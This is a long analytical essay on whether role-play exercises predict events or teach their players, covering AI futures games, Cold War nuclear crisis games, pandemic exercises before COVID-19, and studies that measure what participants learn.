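Gruetzemacher and colleagues want other teams to build and run AI role-plays so that people can compare the lessons. The AI Futures Project's exercise already allows a rough comparison, because cyberattacks happen in every run of that game too, even though its rules are different. But the designers of both games worry about similar risks, so a harder test would be a game by someone who expects AI to progress slowly and no company to gain a decisive lead.

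Finally, facilitators could use the patterns to make predictions. The three facilitators in the study expect the world to be dramatically different in 10 or 20 years, which is too vague to check. They could instead give a probability that the American government will take a majority stake in a leading AI company within two years, or that two rival companies will agree to let outsiders verify a joint safety commitment. Forecasters who had never seen the game could answer the same questions for comparison. Predicting more hacking would prove little, because almost everyone expects it. If the facilitators were consistently more accurate on questions where the two groups disagreed, that would be some evidence that running the games had taught them something about the world.

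## Did Cold War crisis games change nuclear strategy?

American officials played out imaginary crises throughout the Cold War. The evidence is weak for enthusiasts' claims that these games led to the Moscow hotline, predicted failure in Vietnam and turned the Reagan administration away from limited nuclear war. There is better evidence that the games changed how some players felt about making decisions in a crisis.

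### Two rival games at RAND

In the mid-1950s, two divisions of RAND built competing games, both called the Cold War Game. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) compares them using RAND's archives. The mathematicians in one division wanted their game to predict the consequences of American strategy. Their players jointly managed 19 countries, each with an economy of five commodities, and could trade, form alliances, sabotage one another or drop hydrogen bombs. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, described the human player as "something like an analogue computer".

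In one game, the United States and the Soviet Union used hydrogen bombs among their first moves. A third player, who ran a fictional Middle Eastern power, then occupied them both. Another game covered about two years and ended in atomic war.

RAND's social scientists thought the design was ridiculous. Hans Speier, Herbert Goldhamer and their colleagues made their own version and played it four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Specialists acted as governments and could propose almost any move. They submitted each move in writing to a referee, who could reject it as infeasible or leak part of it to a rival. Other players represented "Nature" and introduced events no government controlled, such as a famine or the death of a leader. The fourth game filled nearly all the players' time for a month, and three senior State Department officials took part.

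Nobody used a nuclear weapon in the social scientists' game. W. P. Davison of RAND wrote in 1958 that players acquired "a sense of crushing responsibility", and that people who had called for bold policies became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised. Emery found no explicit moral arguments in the surviving records of either game, but argues that the social scientists' players still made moral choices. On this view, the game's realism engaged their emotions, while the mathematicians' abstractions let players forget the people the bombs would kill.

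The games differed in much more than realism, though. In the mathematicians' game, a hydrogen-bomb attack was an ordinary move with fixed results. Under one line of their table, an attacker that had not yet been hit that year could destroy 50% of the target's capital and 30% of its population, compared with 30% and 15% if it had already been hit. Players may have struck first because the rules rewarded it. In the other game, the Soviet team had chosen a "peaceful" foreign policy, which gave the Americans less reason to consider nuclear weapons.

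Emery acknowledges that players in the mathematicians' game may have been testing its limits or not taking it seriously. But Emery doubts that self-interest explains why players in the other game showed restraint, because self-interest should have restrained both groups. That argument holds only if nuclear war harmed players' interests about equally in both games. The comparison would be stronger if the same people had played both.

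### From MIT to Berlin

Davison took the social scientists' method to MIT, where it interested Lincoln Bloomfield, a political scientist and former State Department official. Bloomfield ran a game there in 1958–59 about a crisis following the collapse of the Polish government. In a lecture at the US Army War College in late 1959, he said people still raised their eyebrows at "grown men playing such games" (Bloomfield, 1959, *Political Gaming*), but military colleges were already trying them out.

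After one MIT game, a graduate student who had played the United States exclaimed, "For the first time in my life I sympathize with John Foster Dulles." The student was a staunch Democrat, and Dulles was the Republican secretary of state. The remark shows how role-play can make a player more sympathetic to a political opponent, but it isn't evidence that the games changed nuclear strategy.

The economist Thomas Schelling brought the games closer to real policy decisions. Walt Rostow, President Kennedy's deputy national security adviser, asked him to design games about a crisis over Berlin. In September 1961, weeks after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, players from the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon acted out a confrontation over Western access to the city. The organisers reported that the teams found it surprisingly hard to start a war.

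In October Kennedy approved a plan for responding to Soviet pressure on Berlin in steps, from diplomacy to conventional force to nuclear weapons. Based on the timing, the games could have influenced policy, but officials had been working on graduated responses since the summer.

A year later, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon official John McNaughton remarked that "this crisis sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, uses the remark to illustrate how closely games could resemble reality. The remark shows that a player saw the resemblance during a real crisis, but not that anyone acted differently because of the games.

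The missile crisis is enough to explain why Washington and Moscow agreed to set up the hotline in June 1963. During the crisis, messages between the two governments took hours to arrive. The idea of a direct line was also older than the Berlin games. Jess Gorkin, the editor of the American magazine Parade, had publicly called for one in 1960. The games may have made some officials readier to accept the idea, because a game in which two teams can reach each other only through umpires makes the lack of a direct line obvious. A convincing case that the games did more would need a document from the negotiations that cites them.

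### Did the SIGMA games foretell failure in Vietnam?

The Pentagon's Joint War Games Agency ran crisis games for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, including the SIGMA series on Vietnam. The Hoover Institution's catalogue record *Sigma I-64* describes a game held on 6–9 April 1964 that tested proposed American strategies in an escalating conflict. It had three teams of about 15 people from the government, the military and the intelligence agencies. The teams made two moves, and umpires used their own judgment to decide the results.

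More senior officials played SIGMA II that September, among them the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, and the head of the Air Force, Curtis LeMay. The historian H. R. McMaster recounts in *Dereliction of Duty* (1997) that American bombing in the game failed to make North Vietnam give up, and the United States was heading for a large ground war. After the game, in March 1965, the United States began sustained bombing of the North and landed its first combat troops.

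SIGMA's result was largely an expert forecast by its umpires, who decided that bombing would fail. A few moves over several days could not test how long North Vietnam would endure bombing. The result closely resembled the actual war, which helps explain why people describe the game as a prophecy. The umpires deserve credit for their forecast, but crediting the method would also require counting the Pentagon's games whose outcomes never happened.

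SIGMA is also poor evidence that games change policy. Officials took the course that had gone badly in a game their own colleagues had played. Perhaps they thought the umpires were too pessimistic, or that the alternatives were worse.

### Proud Prophet and the Reagan administration

Early in the Reagan administration, officials took the idea of fighting a long nuclear war seriously. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War* traces this to guidance that Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger signed in March 1982. In May of that year, a presidential directive called for "a capability to sustain protracted nuclear conflict".

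Proud Prophet began on 13 June 1983 and ran for 12 days spread over seven weeks. Several hundred people from the armed forces, the CIA, the State Department and other agencies took part. Weinberger and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, made the most important American decisions in secret, while stand-ins played their parts in public. Schelling, who had suggested the game, led the umpires. The American side followed NATO doctrine and a modified version of the real nuclear war plan. The Soviet team, also made up of Americans, used Soviet plans as American experts understood them.

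War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, by Frank Jones of the US Army War College, reconstructs the game. The Soviet team attacked the West German capital, Bonn, with a biological agent, and NATO took four days to identify the source. Warsaw Pact forces then invaded and used chemical weapons against NATO air bases. When they started to break through, Weinberger ordered the use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet team replied in kind.

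Both sides moved on to more powerful weapons, and Weinberger eventually ordered massive strikes on the Soviet Union. The two sides explained their actions over a hotline, but neither trusted the other. Paul Bracken, the game's chronicler, estimates that half a billion people died in the initial exchanges and that at least as many more would have died from radiation and starvation.

In Bracken's account, Weinberger and Vessey concluded that many strategic ideas were irresponsible or beyond American capabilities. They discarded the ideas of launching missiles on warning of an attack and using nuclear weapons early in a war. Bracken argues that the game moderated the administration's language and thinking about nuclear war.

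The documents can't confirm this. The Pentagon has declassified the game's report but blacked out the findings and their "real world implications". According to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*, it is not known whether Weinberger ever briefed Reagan on the game. The public story therefore depends heavily on Bracken's 2012 book and a 2022 interview with Phillip Karber, who helped create the game and stood in for Weinberger. Both men were well placed to describe the play, but their recollections decades later can't establish what changed the president's policy.

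The timing counts against the strongest version of the claim. Reagan said in a radio address in April 1982 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", more than a year before Proud Prophet. He had feared nuclear weapons for years, and had received a full briefing on the American war plan that February. A war scare followed the game in autumn 1983, when Soviet leaders worried that a NATO exercise might be cover for a real attack. Mikhail Gorbachev later became a willing partner for Reagan. Any of these could have pushed policy in the direction Bracken describes.

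Historians can at least check how much written policy changed by comparing the May 1982 directive with a later one from 1986. The National Security Archive's *US Nuclear Weapons Posture During Cold War* (2020) includes fully declassified versions of both. Even a large difference would not show what caused the change, but if the 1986 directive kept the plans for protracted war, Proud Prophet cannot have ended them.

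The players' conclusions about the Soviet Union are also doubtful, because Americans played the Soviet side. Karber recalls that the American side expected limited strikes to persuade the Soviet side to accept a ceasefire, but they did not. Frank Jones takes this as a sign that the Americans had misunderstood Soviet doctrine. The game better supports a more modest finding that Jones quotes from the report: signals that seem clear to the sender can be hard for the other side to understand. If colleagues from the same government misread one another, enemies could easily do so too.

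Another exercise has a clearer connection to policy. In March 1982 the government rehearsed a nuclear war in which an attack on Washington killed the president, played by former secretary of state William Rogers. In NINE LIVES, a linked exercise that a CIA official called a "hodgepodge" of realistic and implausible play, participants practised sending possible successors to secret locations. That September Reagan signed a directive that adopted this idea, but the idea dated from the Carter administration, so the 1982 exercise did not produce it. The directive also changed a procedure, which an exercise can test much more directly than a strategy for deterring the Soviet Union.

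### Why did players hold back?

Proud Prophet was unusual in ending with nuclear war. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) studied the records of 26 American games held between 1958 and 1972, including some from MIT and the Pentagon. Players used nuclear weapons in only two of them, whereas players of SIGNAL, the online game described earlier, used them in most games.

Pauly looked for the reasons players gave for holding back, and a single game could contain several:

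| Reason | Games in which players gave it |
|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation or escalation | 12 |
| No military need for nuclear weapons | 9 |
| Damage to reputation | 8 |
| Ethics | 3 |
| Fear of setting a precedent | 1 |

The first SIGMA game is one of the nine, and the only reason recorded there was military need. The low count for ethics is a problem for the view that a moral taboo has prevented nuclear war. Emery replies that strategists had learned to keep moral feelings out of professional discussion, so their silence doesn't show that they had none. That may be true, but it makes the moral explanation very hard to test, because it would fit the evidence whether or not strategists talked about morality.

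Ludvik questions roughly a quarter of Pauly's classifications of players' reasons and wants more detail about the scenarios. For example, one entry describes a game only as a "Poland crisis". If that crisis resembled the Hungarian uprising of 1956, when NATO stayed out as Soviet troops crushed the revolt, nuclear restraint would need no special explanation. A game called DETEX is more informative because its designers tried to make small nuclear weapons attractive and low-risk, and the American players still could not see how using them would deter further attacks.

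The circumstances in which players used nuclear weapons may matter more than how often they used them. In the MIT games that went nuclear, American troops were facing serious defeat. Weinberger also gave his first nuclear order in Proud Prophet as NATO's defences were giving way. Pauly's low figure may partly reflect how seldom designers put American forces in that position. Proud Prophet is also a problem for Emery's argument about realism, since it used real war plans and the real defence secretary and still ended in catastrophe.

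Sceptics argue that players behave as they do simply because it is a game. Nobody dies, so they can escalate out of curiosity. Players in Proud Prophet were supposed to test existing plans, and stopping early would have left the later stages untested. *Politically Unthinkable* (2024) asks why nuclear weapons are used in scenarios but not in practice, and argues that designers should include the political obstacles leaders face in real crises.

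But a game can also make people more cautious. An official may not want to order a nuclear strike in front of colleagues, and some of the players in Pauly's games worried about their standing with their peers. Emery suggests that RAND's players feared that escalation in the game might encourage it in reality. If sceptics attribute both restraint and escalation to the game setting, they explain little unless they can predict which games will produce which.

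Pauly found that senior officials and strategists were more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s. Experience may have made the officials and strategists cautious, in which case their restraint is some evidence of how they would act in a real crisis. But unlike the students, they also had careers and reputations to protect in front of the other players. The comparison doesn't settle which explanation is right, though having officials submit their orders anonymously would help separate the two.

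Many players almost certainly took the games seriously. In a survey about the MIT games, 65% of 77 participants reported "extreme" or "intense" emotional involvement. Such involvement makes frivolous decisions less likely, but players could still decide differently when the consequences are real.

### Prediction or education?

RAND's researchers argued early on about what games were for. Helmer hoped that a good enough model would predict how a strategy would turn out. In *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, Goldhamer and Speier (1959) listed three benefits: educating players, testing a strategy before it is used in reality, and finding problems for further research. The second is close to Helmer's aim, but Goldhamer had written in 1954 that the social scientists' game was not meant as a quick and effective test of strategies. He expected its value to come from players having to defend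 their judgements and discuss the questions that arose.

Averch and Lavin (1964), in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, used three RAND gaming experiments to compare decisions and escalation in games with those in real crises. That same year, Schelling and two RAND colleagues, Robert Levine and William Jones, debated the strengths and weaknesses of crisis games in papers they circulated through RAND's internal mail (*Crisis Games and RAND*, 2007). Schelling was enthusiastic about the games, while Levine was sceptical. Levine republished the exchange in 1991 as *Crisis games 27 years later* because he thought the issues were still relevant (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991).

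Schelling's best-known argument for games is that nobody, however clever, can list the things that would never occur to them. Someone planning alone imagines an opponent who notices the intended signal and responds to it. A real opponent may miss the signal or respond to something the planner had thought unimportant. This is a strong argument for playing games, even if they don't predict anything. A surprise in a game reveals a possible weakness in a plan, which analysts can examine by other means.

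A crisis game does not show how likely a surprising outcome is, and on this point the sceptics have the better case. A player who has just been through one vivid crisis may give it far more weight than all the others the group could have played. Proud Prophet could reasonably have led Weinberger to doubt that a limited nuclear war would stay limited, but the game could not show how often such a war would get out of control.

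RAND once compared some of its games with what happened later. In 1962 its staff played SAFE, a game about planning nuclear forces, six times. In *A Retrospective Look at Some Strategy and Force Evaluation Games*, Brown and Paxson (1975) compared the American and Soviet forces that players had built over ten imagined years with the real ones. The main reasons for the differences included unforeseen changes in policy and technology. RAND had intended SAFE for orientation, not forecasting, and the game had no role-playing, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well crisis games predict leaders' decisions. But forces are much easier to count than intentions, and even when planning forces, the players missed important changes within ten years.

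## Did pandemic exercises foresee what happened with COVID-19?

COVID-19 arrived within months of two pandemic exercises, which allows a more direct check than RAND's comparison of imagined and real nuclear forces. Players and organisers foresaw mask shortages and confusion over who was in charge. But the largest exercises rehearsed influenza, governments did not address many of the findings, and hardly anyone rehearsed a pandemic in which political leaders play down the danger.

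### Small groups and whole governments

The best-known American exercises came from a team now at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and each put a few prominent people around a table. Dark Winter, in 2001, began with terrorists releasing smallpox in American shopping malls (Pearce, 2019, *Pandemic simulation exercise spotlights massive preparedness gap*). Atlantic Storm, in 2005, also used smallpox, but its players acted as the leaders of several allied countries.

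In the Clade X exercise in May 2018, ten people played US government leaders at a series of National Security Council meetings. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed to prevent or reduce the* (2018) describes a moderately contagious and moderately lethal virus and a catastrophic ending. CSIS's *Clade X Pandemic Simulation Exercise*, which covers a later run with members of Congress, describes the virus as deliberately engineered.

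At Event 201, on 18 October 2019, fifteen leaders from government, business and public health formed a "Pandemic Emergency Board" to advise on a fictional coronavirus called CAPS, according to Diplomatic Courier's *A Global Health Crisis in Four Parts*. In the scenario, the virus emerged on Brazilian pig farms and spread to every country. Eric Toner of the Johns Hopkins center described the center's exercises as "primarily educational tools" in Contagion's *Johns Hopkins Initiative Hopes to Better Prepare for Pandemics*, so their organisers did not intend them as forecasts.

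Government exercises were much larger and tested real plans with the people who would have to use them. In August 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion for four days with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the story, tourists caught a new influenza virus in China and carried it around the world. Forecasters in the scenario expected 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die, according to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020).

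The main source on the British exercises is the first report of the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, Hallett (2024), *Module 1 report*. More than 5,000 people took part in Winter Willow, an influenza exercise in early 2007. Exercise Alice, in February 2016, dealt with MERS, a deadly disease caused by a coronavirus. Its scenario began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. That October, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which was built around four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis centre. Its scenario was an influenza pandemic that affected up to half the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths.

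### The exercises and 2020, point by point

| Issue | In the exercises | In 2020 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen | Influenza in Winter Willow, Cygnus and Crimson Contagion; coronaviruses in Alice and Event 201 | A new coronavirus | Wrong in the largest exercises, foreseen in two smaller ones |
| Spread without symptoms | Alice's players discussed isolating people without symptoms; in Event 201, people with mild symptoms spread the virus | People without symptoms spread the virus widely | Partly foreseen |
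| Testing | Alice's players asked for a plan to expand testing; no UK exercise tried mass testing | The UK built mass testing from scratch; early American test kits were faulty | Mostly missed |
| Protective equipment | Crimson Contagion's players expected shortages, with other countries keeping their own supplies | Hospitals and care homes ran short | Foreseen |
| Confusion over authority | In Crimson Contagion, two agencies sent the White House separate briefings | The White House changed the lead agency in March; the four UK nations set different rules | Foreseen |
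| Lockdowns | No UK exercise included one | Governments ordered people to stay at home | Missed in the UK |
| School closures | Crimson Contagion's players struggled with the cost and uneven timing | Schools closed for months in many places | Foreseen |
| Misinformation | Event 201's players discussed how to counter it | False claims about the virus, treatments and vaccines spread widely | Foreseen |
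| Vaccine speed | Event 201's designers ruled out a vaccine in the first year | Vaccinations began in December | Wrong: too pessimistic |
| Conduct of leaders | Players mostly took the threat seriously | Some leaders played it down or broke their own rules | Missed |

Some of the correct findings were specific. During Crimson Contagion, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended that states delay the start of school by six weeks. Chicago's health department roughly estimated that closures would cost the city $40 million a week, or about $240 million for the whole delay. State officials realised that some children get their only hot meals at school. Several states concluded that closing schools was much more complicated than they had thought, and districts across the country found the same in March 2020.

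This table makes the exercises look more accurate than they were, because it covers issues we now know were important. Players also spent time on problems that mattered much less in 2020, such as distributing antiviral drugs for influenza in Winter Willow and halting seasonal flu vaccination in Crimson Contagion. Pearce sums up the lesson of every Johns Hopkins exercise as "We are nowhere near prepared." Because the general warning was always the same, it could not show which countries were in the most danger.

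Cygnus still gave a better picture of the UK's preparedness than the view widely held in Britain and abroad in 2019, and supported by an international index, that the country was among the best prepared in the world. The Cygnus report had already concluded that British plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

### A small coronavirus and a huge influenza

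Because Crimson Contagion simulated influenza, its players had two tools that were unavailable at the start of COVID-19. The government already held a vaccine against a related strain that could serve as a first dose, and one class of antiviral drugs worked. The UK's 2011 influenza strategy treated widespread infection as inevitable. According to Hallett, its main aim was to manage the resulting casualties rather than prevent them. Officials who consider widespread infection inevitable have little reason to build a system for testing and tracing millions of people.

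British officials had considered coronaviruses, though. In June 2003, after the country's first case of SARS, they held Exercise Shipshape and noted the importance of contact tracing, isolation, protective equipment and a strategy for care homes. Valverde, an international exercise in 2015, featured a new coronavirus from an invented South American country. A year later, players in Exercise Alice discussed using hotels for isolation and asked how South Korea had controlled MERS in 2015, when it quarantined about 17,000 people.

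But these exercises imagined small outbreaks. Public Health England, the agency responsible for infectious diseases, described a few hundred cases as "large scale". The UK therefore rehearsed containing a small coronavirus outbreak and coping with an enormous influenza pandemic, but never containing an enormous outbreak. Hallett found that nobody at the health department or Public Health England had considered Alice and Cygnus together and asked how the country might slow or stop a new pandemic disease. They could have done so by reading the two reports, without running another exercise.

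As a result, officials had to improvise much of the response. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the Inquiry that lockdown was "an ad hoc public health intervention contrived in real time".

Event 201 came closest to the real disease, and this fed conspiracy theories that its hosts, who included the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, had known about the virus or planned its release. In January 2020 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2020) published a statement explaining that the exercise had not been a prediction. A coronavirus was an obvious choice for the scenario because the World Health Organization had put SARS and MERS, both caused by coronaviruses, on its list of research priorities in 2017 and 2018. Other organisers had chosen smallpox, influenza or an engineered virus, and with that many scenarios, one was quite likely to resemble the next pandemic.

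### Findings that nobody acted on

Alice shows that a better choice of disease would not have been enough. Its players planned for a coronavirus and produced a list of 12 actions, but the health department never assigned the actions to anyone. Officials completed some of the work, but not the briefing on South Korea or the plan comparing quarantine with self-isolation. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, did not learn until 2022 that Alice had taken place.

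Cygnus received more attention. In February 2017 a committee of ministers agreed to consider encouraging people outside essential services to stay at home. It also wanted planning for different kinds of pandemic and work on more radical ways to control transmission. A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board then left all three ideas out of its work plan. The committee never met again, and the board did not meet for a year from November 2018. By June 2020, work on 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus was still incomplete.

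Many of the staff had moved to Operation Yellowhammer, the government's preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. This explains only some of the delay, because the board had planned to finish in early 2018 and was already behind. Hallett also blames bureaucracy, secrecy and frequent changes of staff, and argues that exercises and reports had become ends in themselves. The board may even have made inaction easier. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him that "everything was in hand".

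Hallett concludes that the UK would have been far better prepared if governments had acted on the lessons of past exercises. This conclusion is most convincing for social care. Cygnus's players had warned that care services would need support if hospitals moved patients into them. In October 2026 the Inquiry found that poor local planning had contributed to the pandemic's devastating impact on adult social care, as Ford (2026) reports in *Local government pandemic planning criticised by Covid Inquiry*. But completing all 22 of Cygnus's lessons would probably not have given the country mass testing, because the exercise did not deal with stopping the virus early. Alice's neglected list might have helped more with that.

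The American government had much less time. HHS had a draft report on Crimson Contagion by October 2019, but the final version has an introductory message dated 9 December and a cover dated January 2020. HuffPost, citing The New York Times, reported that the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons. This criticism is unfair where the remedy was new factories for masks and syringes, which nobody could have built in a few months.

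That claim is fairer for problems that officials could have settled in writing. Players were unsure whether the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry, could be used to obtain medical supplies. HHS was supposed to lead the response but had no power to assign tasks to other departments and no money to pay them. It had designed the exercises partly because the 2009 influenza pandemic and the Ebola and Zika outbreaks had shown a need to prepare for emergencies not led by FEMA, the disaster agency. But in March 2020, the White House put FEMA in charge of the COVID-19 response.

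### The weeks and the leaders that the exercises left out

Cygnus was set in the seventh week of its pandemic. Crimson Contagion also began in the seventh week, 47 days after the first American case. By then, in its scenario, HHS had declared a public health emergency, the World Health Organization had declared a pandemic, and CDC had advised on school openings. The organisers had therefore assumed that leaders would recognise the danger in time, and the players started from that point.

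The 47th day after the first confirmed American case was 7 March 2020. Two days later, President Trump tweeted a comparison of the virus's death toll with that of ordinary flu and pointed out that flu did not shut anything down. Later that month, he told the journalist Bob Woodward that he liked playing the virus down. British police later fined Prime Minister Boris Johnson for attending a gathering that broke his government's lockdown rules.

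The exercises made good conduct easy, so the players' behavior doesn't show that they were better people than the real leaders. Event 201's players sat on a board that could only give advice, so the exercise could not show a president ignoring it. Players also had no election to worry about, and nobody would lose a job or business because of what they recommended. Clade X ended in catastrophe even with experienced people in the main roles, so its designers clearly did not think that good intentions were enough. But a scenario in which sensible people fail prepares officials for a different problem than a president who contradicts them on television.

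HHS recognised part of this gap and recommended in its report that future exercises examine "the political aspects involved in managing pandemics". Government staff can hardly write a scenario in which their own president misleads the public, but outside organisers have more freedom. They could, for example, secretly instruct one player to put re-election ahead of public health.

AI exercises that start after a crisis has broken out, as RAND's do, also give players little practice at noticing a problem while others still deny it.

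### Did the exercises help anyway?

Defenders of exercises argue that even one about the wrong disease introduces people to colleagues they will need later and shows them how their plans work. Hallett accepts much of this. Her report criticises almost every British exercise, but she recommends holding a national one at least every three years.

There is little direct evidence that pandemic exercises improved the response to COVID-19. HHS reported that its staff and FEMA's had learned more about each other's capabilities during Crimson Contagion, and that senior officials had managed to hold meetings remotely. Both were useful in 2020. But HHS wrote this before the pandemic, so its report shows what participants had practised but not whether the practice helped. A better test would compare the 12 states that took part with those that did not. Researchers would have to allow for bad luck, because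 New York took part and was among the first states to suffer a severe outbreak.

The clearest benefit in Britain was the influenza pandemic bill that officials drafted after Cygnus. It became the basis of the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed within a week in March 2020. Officials had also done some of the work on managing large numbers of deaths. The benefit of the legislation was limited, however, because ministers imposed the English lockdown under a public health law from 1984.

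Operation Yellowhammer indirectly supports the defenders' case. Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, told the Inquiry that it had made the country "match fit" for COVID-19. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff, whom it could move to the pandemic response, and had learned more about the supply of medicines. Dowden had an interest in defending the operation, which had also delayed the work on Cygnus. Still, extra staff and knowledge of supply chains are useful in most emergencies, whatever scenario officials planned for.

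The most encouraging example is from South Korea, where disease control specialists held a tabletop exercise in December 2019 about a family who returned from China with an unexplained pneumonia. They worked out how they would identify and test for the cause, and weeks later they faced almost exactly that problem. But South Korea had also expanded its laboratories and isolation beds after the MERS outbreak, so it is hard to say how much the exercise helped. Experience of a real outbreak does not always help either. Hallett thinks the 2009 influenza pandemic gave the British government a false sense of security because it was mild in Britain.

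### Exercise Pegasus

The UK tried to correct some of these mistakes with Exercise Pegasus in autumn 2025, which HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy* calls the largest pandemic exercise in the country's history. Thousands of people took part over three main days in September and October. The scenario involved a new enterovirus from a fictional island, according to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 4th November 2025* (2025). Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis.

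Pegasus covered the emergence of the disease and attempts to contain it and limit the damage, so its players rehearsed the early weeks that Cygnus had skipped. The government also planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for summer 2026. The exercise used an enterovirus instead of influenza, but officials still had only one disease to practise on.

The UK government has published little about the results of Pegasus. Its *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which replaces the influenza strategy of 2011, says it drew on early findings from the exercise. The government promised a full report in winter 2026, and none appears to have come out by early December.

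Hallett had recommended publishing the findings of every exercise within three months and an action plan within six. Live play in the first three phases ended on 5 November 2025, according to Dalton (2025), in *Disease Control*. Counting from that date, the report was due in early February 2026. Ministers could reply that the exercise was not over until the recovery phase. But until they publish the report and an action plan, outsiders cannot check which weaknesses the players found or who is responsible for fixing them.

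## What do participants learn, and how is it measured?

Cygnus and Alice produced lists of work for the British government to do. Most AI futures exercises are not backed by a ministry, so their main product is what the players learn. Organisers have written a good deal about what they think players learn, but there is very little measurement of it.

### What facilitators and players report

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe several changes in people who played Intelligence Rising, which they label "facilitator impressions" based on talking to players during and just after games. One is that players came to see radical change from AI as possible, which let them openly discuss a subject they might have found too speculative at work. The facilitators think acting out a path to a very different future often conveyed this possibility better than abstract discussion.

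The players' worries also changed during a session. In the first couple of turns, especially before the release of ChatGPT, they tended to worry about data privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms. Later they worried about catastrophe. The facilitators think this shows the game broadens players' view of the risks. But the most powerful systems come last in the technology tree, so players would be discussing them by the end even if their opinions hadn't changed.

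The facilitators also report that many players became humbler about planning, because other teams kept wrecking their plans. A first-hand account by one of the American players in the game recounted earlier gives some support for this. The player had about two minutes to respond to Alphabet's research and couldn't think of anything to do. The player wrote afterwards that, before that game, they had never had a visceral sense of the kind of mistake that could destroy everyone.

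According to the facilitators, players also learned that cybersecurity and computing power matter more than most discussion of AI suggests. Steven Adler drew a similar lesson from a different game when he advised monitoring the messages between AI agents. Both lessons may be right, but the rules of Intelligence Rising reward players for hacking, so its players would probably learn to fear hackers even if the real threat were smaller.

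Finally, the facilitators believe that playing a rival made its motives and constraints easier to understand. The person who played China in that same game thought the moves were roughly in line with how Chinese officials behave abroad. But the player also thought the moves gave too much weight to China's reputation overseas, because real politicians care more about keeping their positions at home. This is still one outsider's guess about Chinese politics, and a player can leave a game with a more detailed picture of a rival that is no more accurate.

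Enjoyment is easier to establish than learning. After more than 30 early events with 3 to 70 people each, Avin and colleagues reported that satisfaction appeared high and most players were interested in playing again. The format seems to matter, since Gruetzemacher told Axios that people in online games tend to lose interest or work on their emails.

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising have had more exposure to the game than anyone else, but it prepared them only partly for real events. They say they weren't prepared for ChatGPT at a gut level, though they could still reason their way to a new view of AI progress and change their work accordingly. If years of running the game did not prepare their instincts, playing it for one afternoon is unlikely to prepare a minister's. Being able to adjust quickly may be more useful, but the facilitators also study AI for a living, which could explain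 why they adjusted even if the game didn't help.

A more rigorous evaluation of the players has been slow to appear. In 2024 Gruetzemacher and colleagues listed a study led by Lara Mani of CSER as forthcoming. In the journal version of their own paper, published in February 2025, they still said that results from surveys and interviews would come "in due course", and none appear to have been published by early December 2026. CSER says the designers simplified parts of the game partly to make evaluation easier. It also says it surveys participants before and after sessions, observes the games and collects assessments from facilitators, so much of the necessary data may already exist.

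### Enjoyment, belief, skill and action

If a civil servant plays an AI game for an afternoon and calls it valuable, they could mean any of five outcomes, each of which needs different evidence.

| Outcome | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | The civil servant wants to play again | A rating on the day |
| Changed belief | Their estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2035 rises from 10% to 40% | The same question before and after |
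| Better-calibrated belief | Events they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time | Many forecasts, scored later |
| New skill | They spot a loophole in a draft treaty | A test on an unfamiliar case |
| Changed action | They persuade their ministry to audit an AI supplier | Records from months later, with non-players for comparison |

Most of what the facilitators report is changed belief, and a game could make transformative AI feel more plausible while making players' estimates worse.

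### What researchers have measured

The most detailed measurements come from games about today's image generators, which differ greatly from ten-year role-plays. *Designing Transformational Games to Support Socio-ethical Reasoning about Generative AI* (Solyst, Nakigozi and colleagues, 2026) tested two games with 16 girls aged 13 to 18 at a five-day summer workshop.

In Diversity Duel, two pairs compete to make an image generator show a group such as "construction workers" as diverse. Each pair has 45 seconds to write a prompt of up to six words without using the word "diverse". All four players vote on the better image, and the word limit then drops to five and later to four. In Secret Agent, four players take turns adding two words to a shared prompt, while one of them tries to make the image less diverse without getting caught.

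Before playing Diversity Duel, ten girls said that a set of generated images was good and one said it was not. Afterwards, five said the images were good and seven said they were not. But the girls saw doctors and nurses before the game and executives and their assistants after it, so some of the change may have come from the images. Showing half the girls the sets in the opposite order would have controlled for this.

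In Secret Agent, the number of players who disagreed with the statement "Bias in AI is not harmful" rose from seven to thirteen. Solyst and colleagues count this as progress, but they designed the game to teach that AI needs some bias to work and that only some bias is harmful. A player who had learned only that all bias is bad would also disagree with the statement, and one girl concluded afterwards that bias is "harmful in any way".

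The researchers judged from the girls' written answers that eight understood more after Diversity Duel, six showed no change and two understood less. The eight who improved were nearly 17 on average, and the six who didn't change were about 13. After Secret Agent, the younger girls tended to improve, perhaps because the older ones already had good answers. The workshop also included lessons on AI and stereotypes, and no group took the lessons without the games, so the study can't separate the effects of the two.

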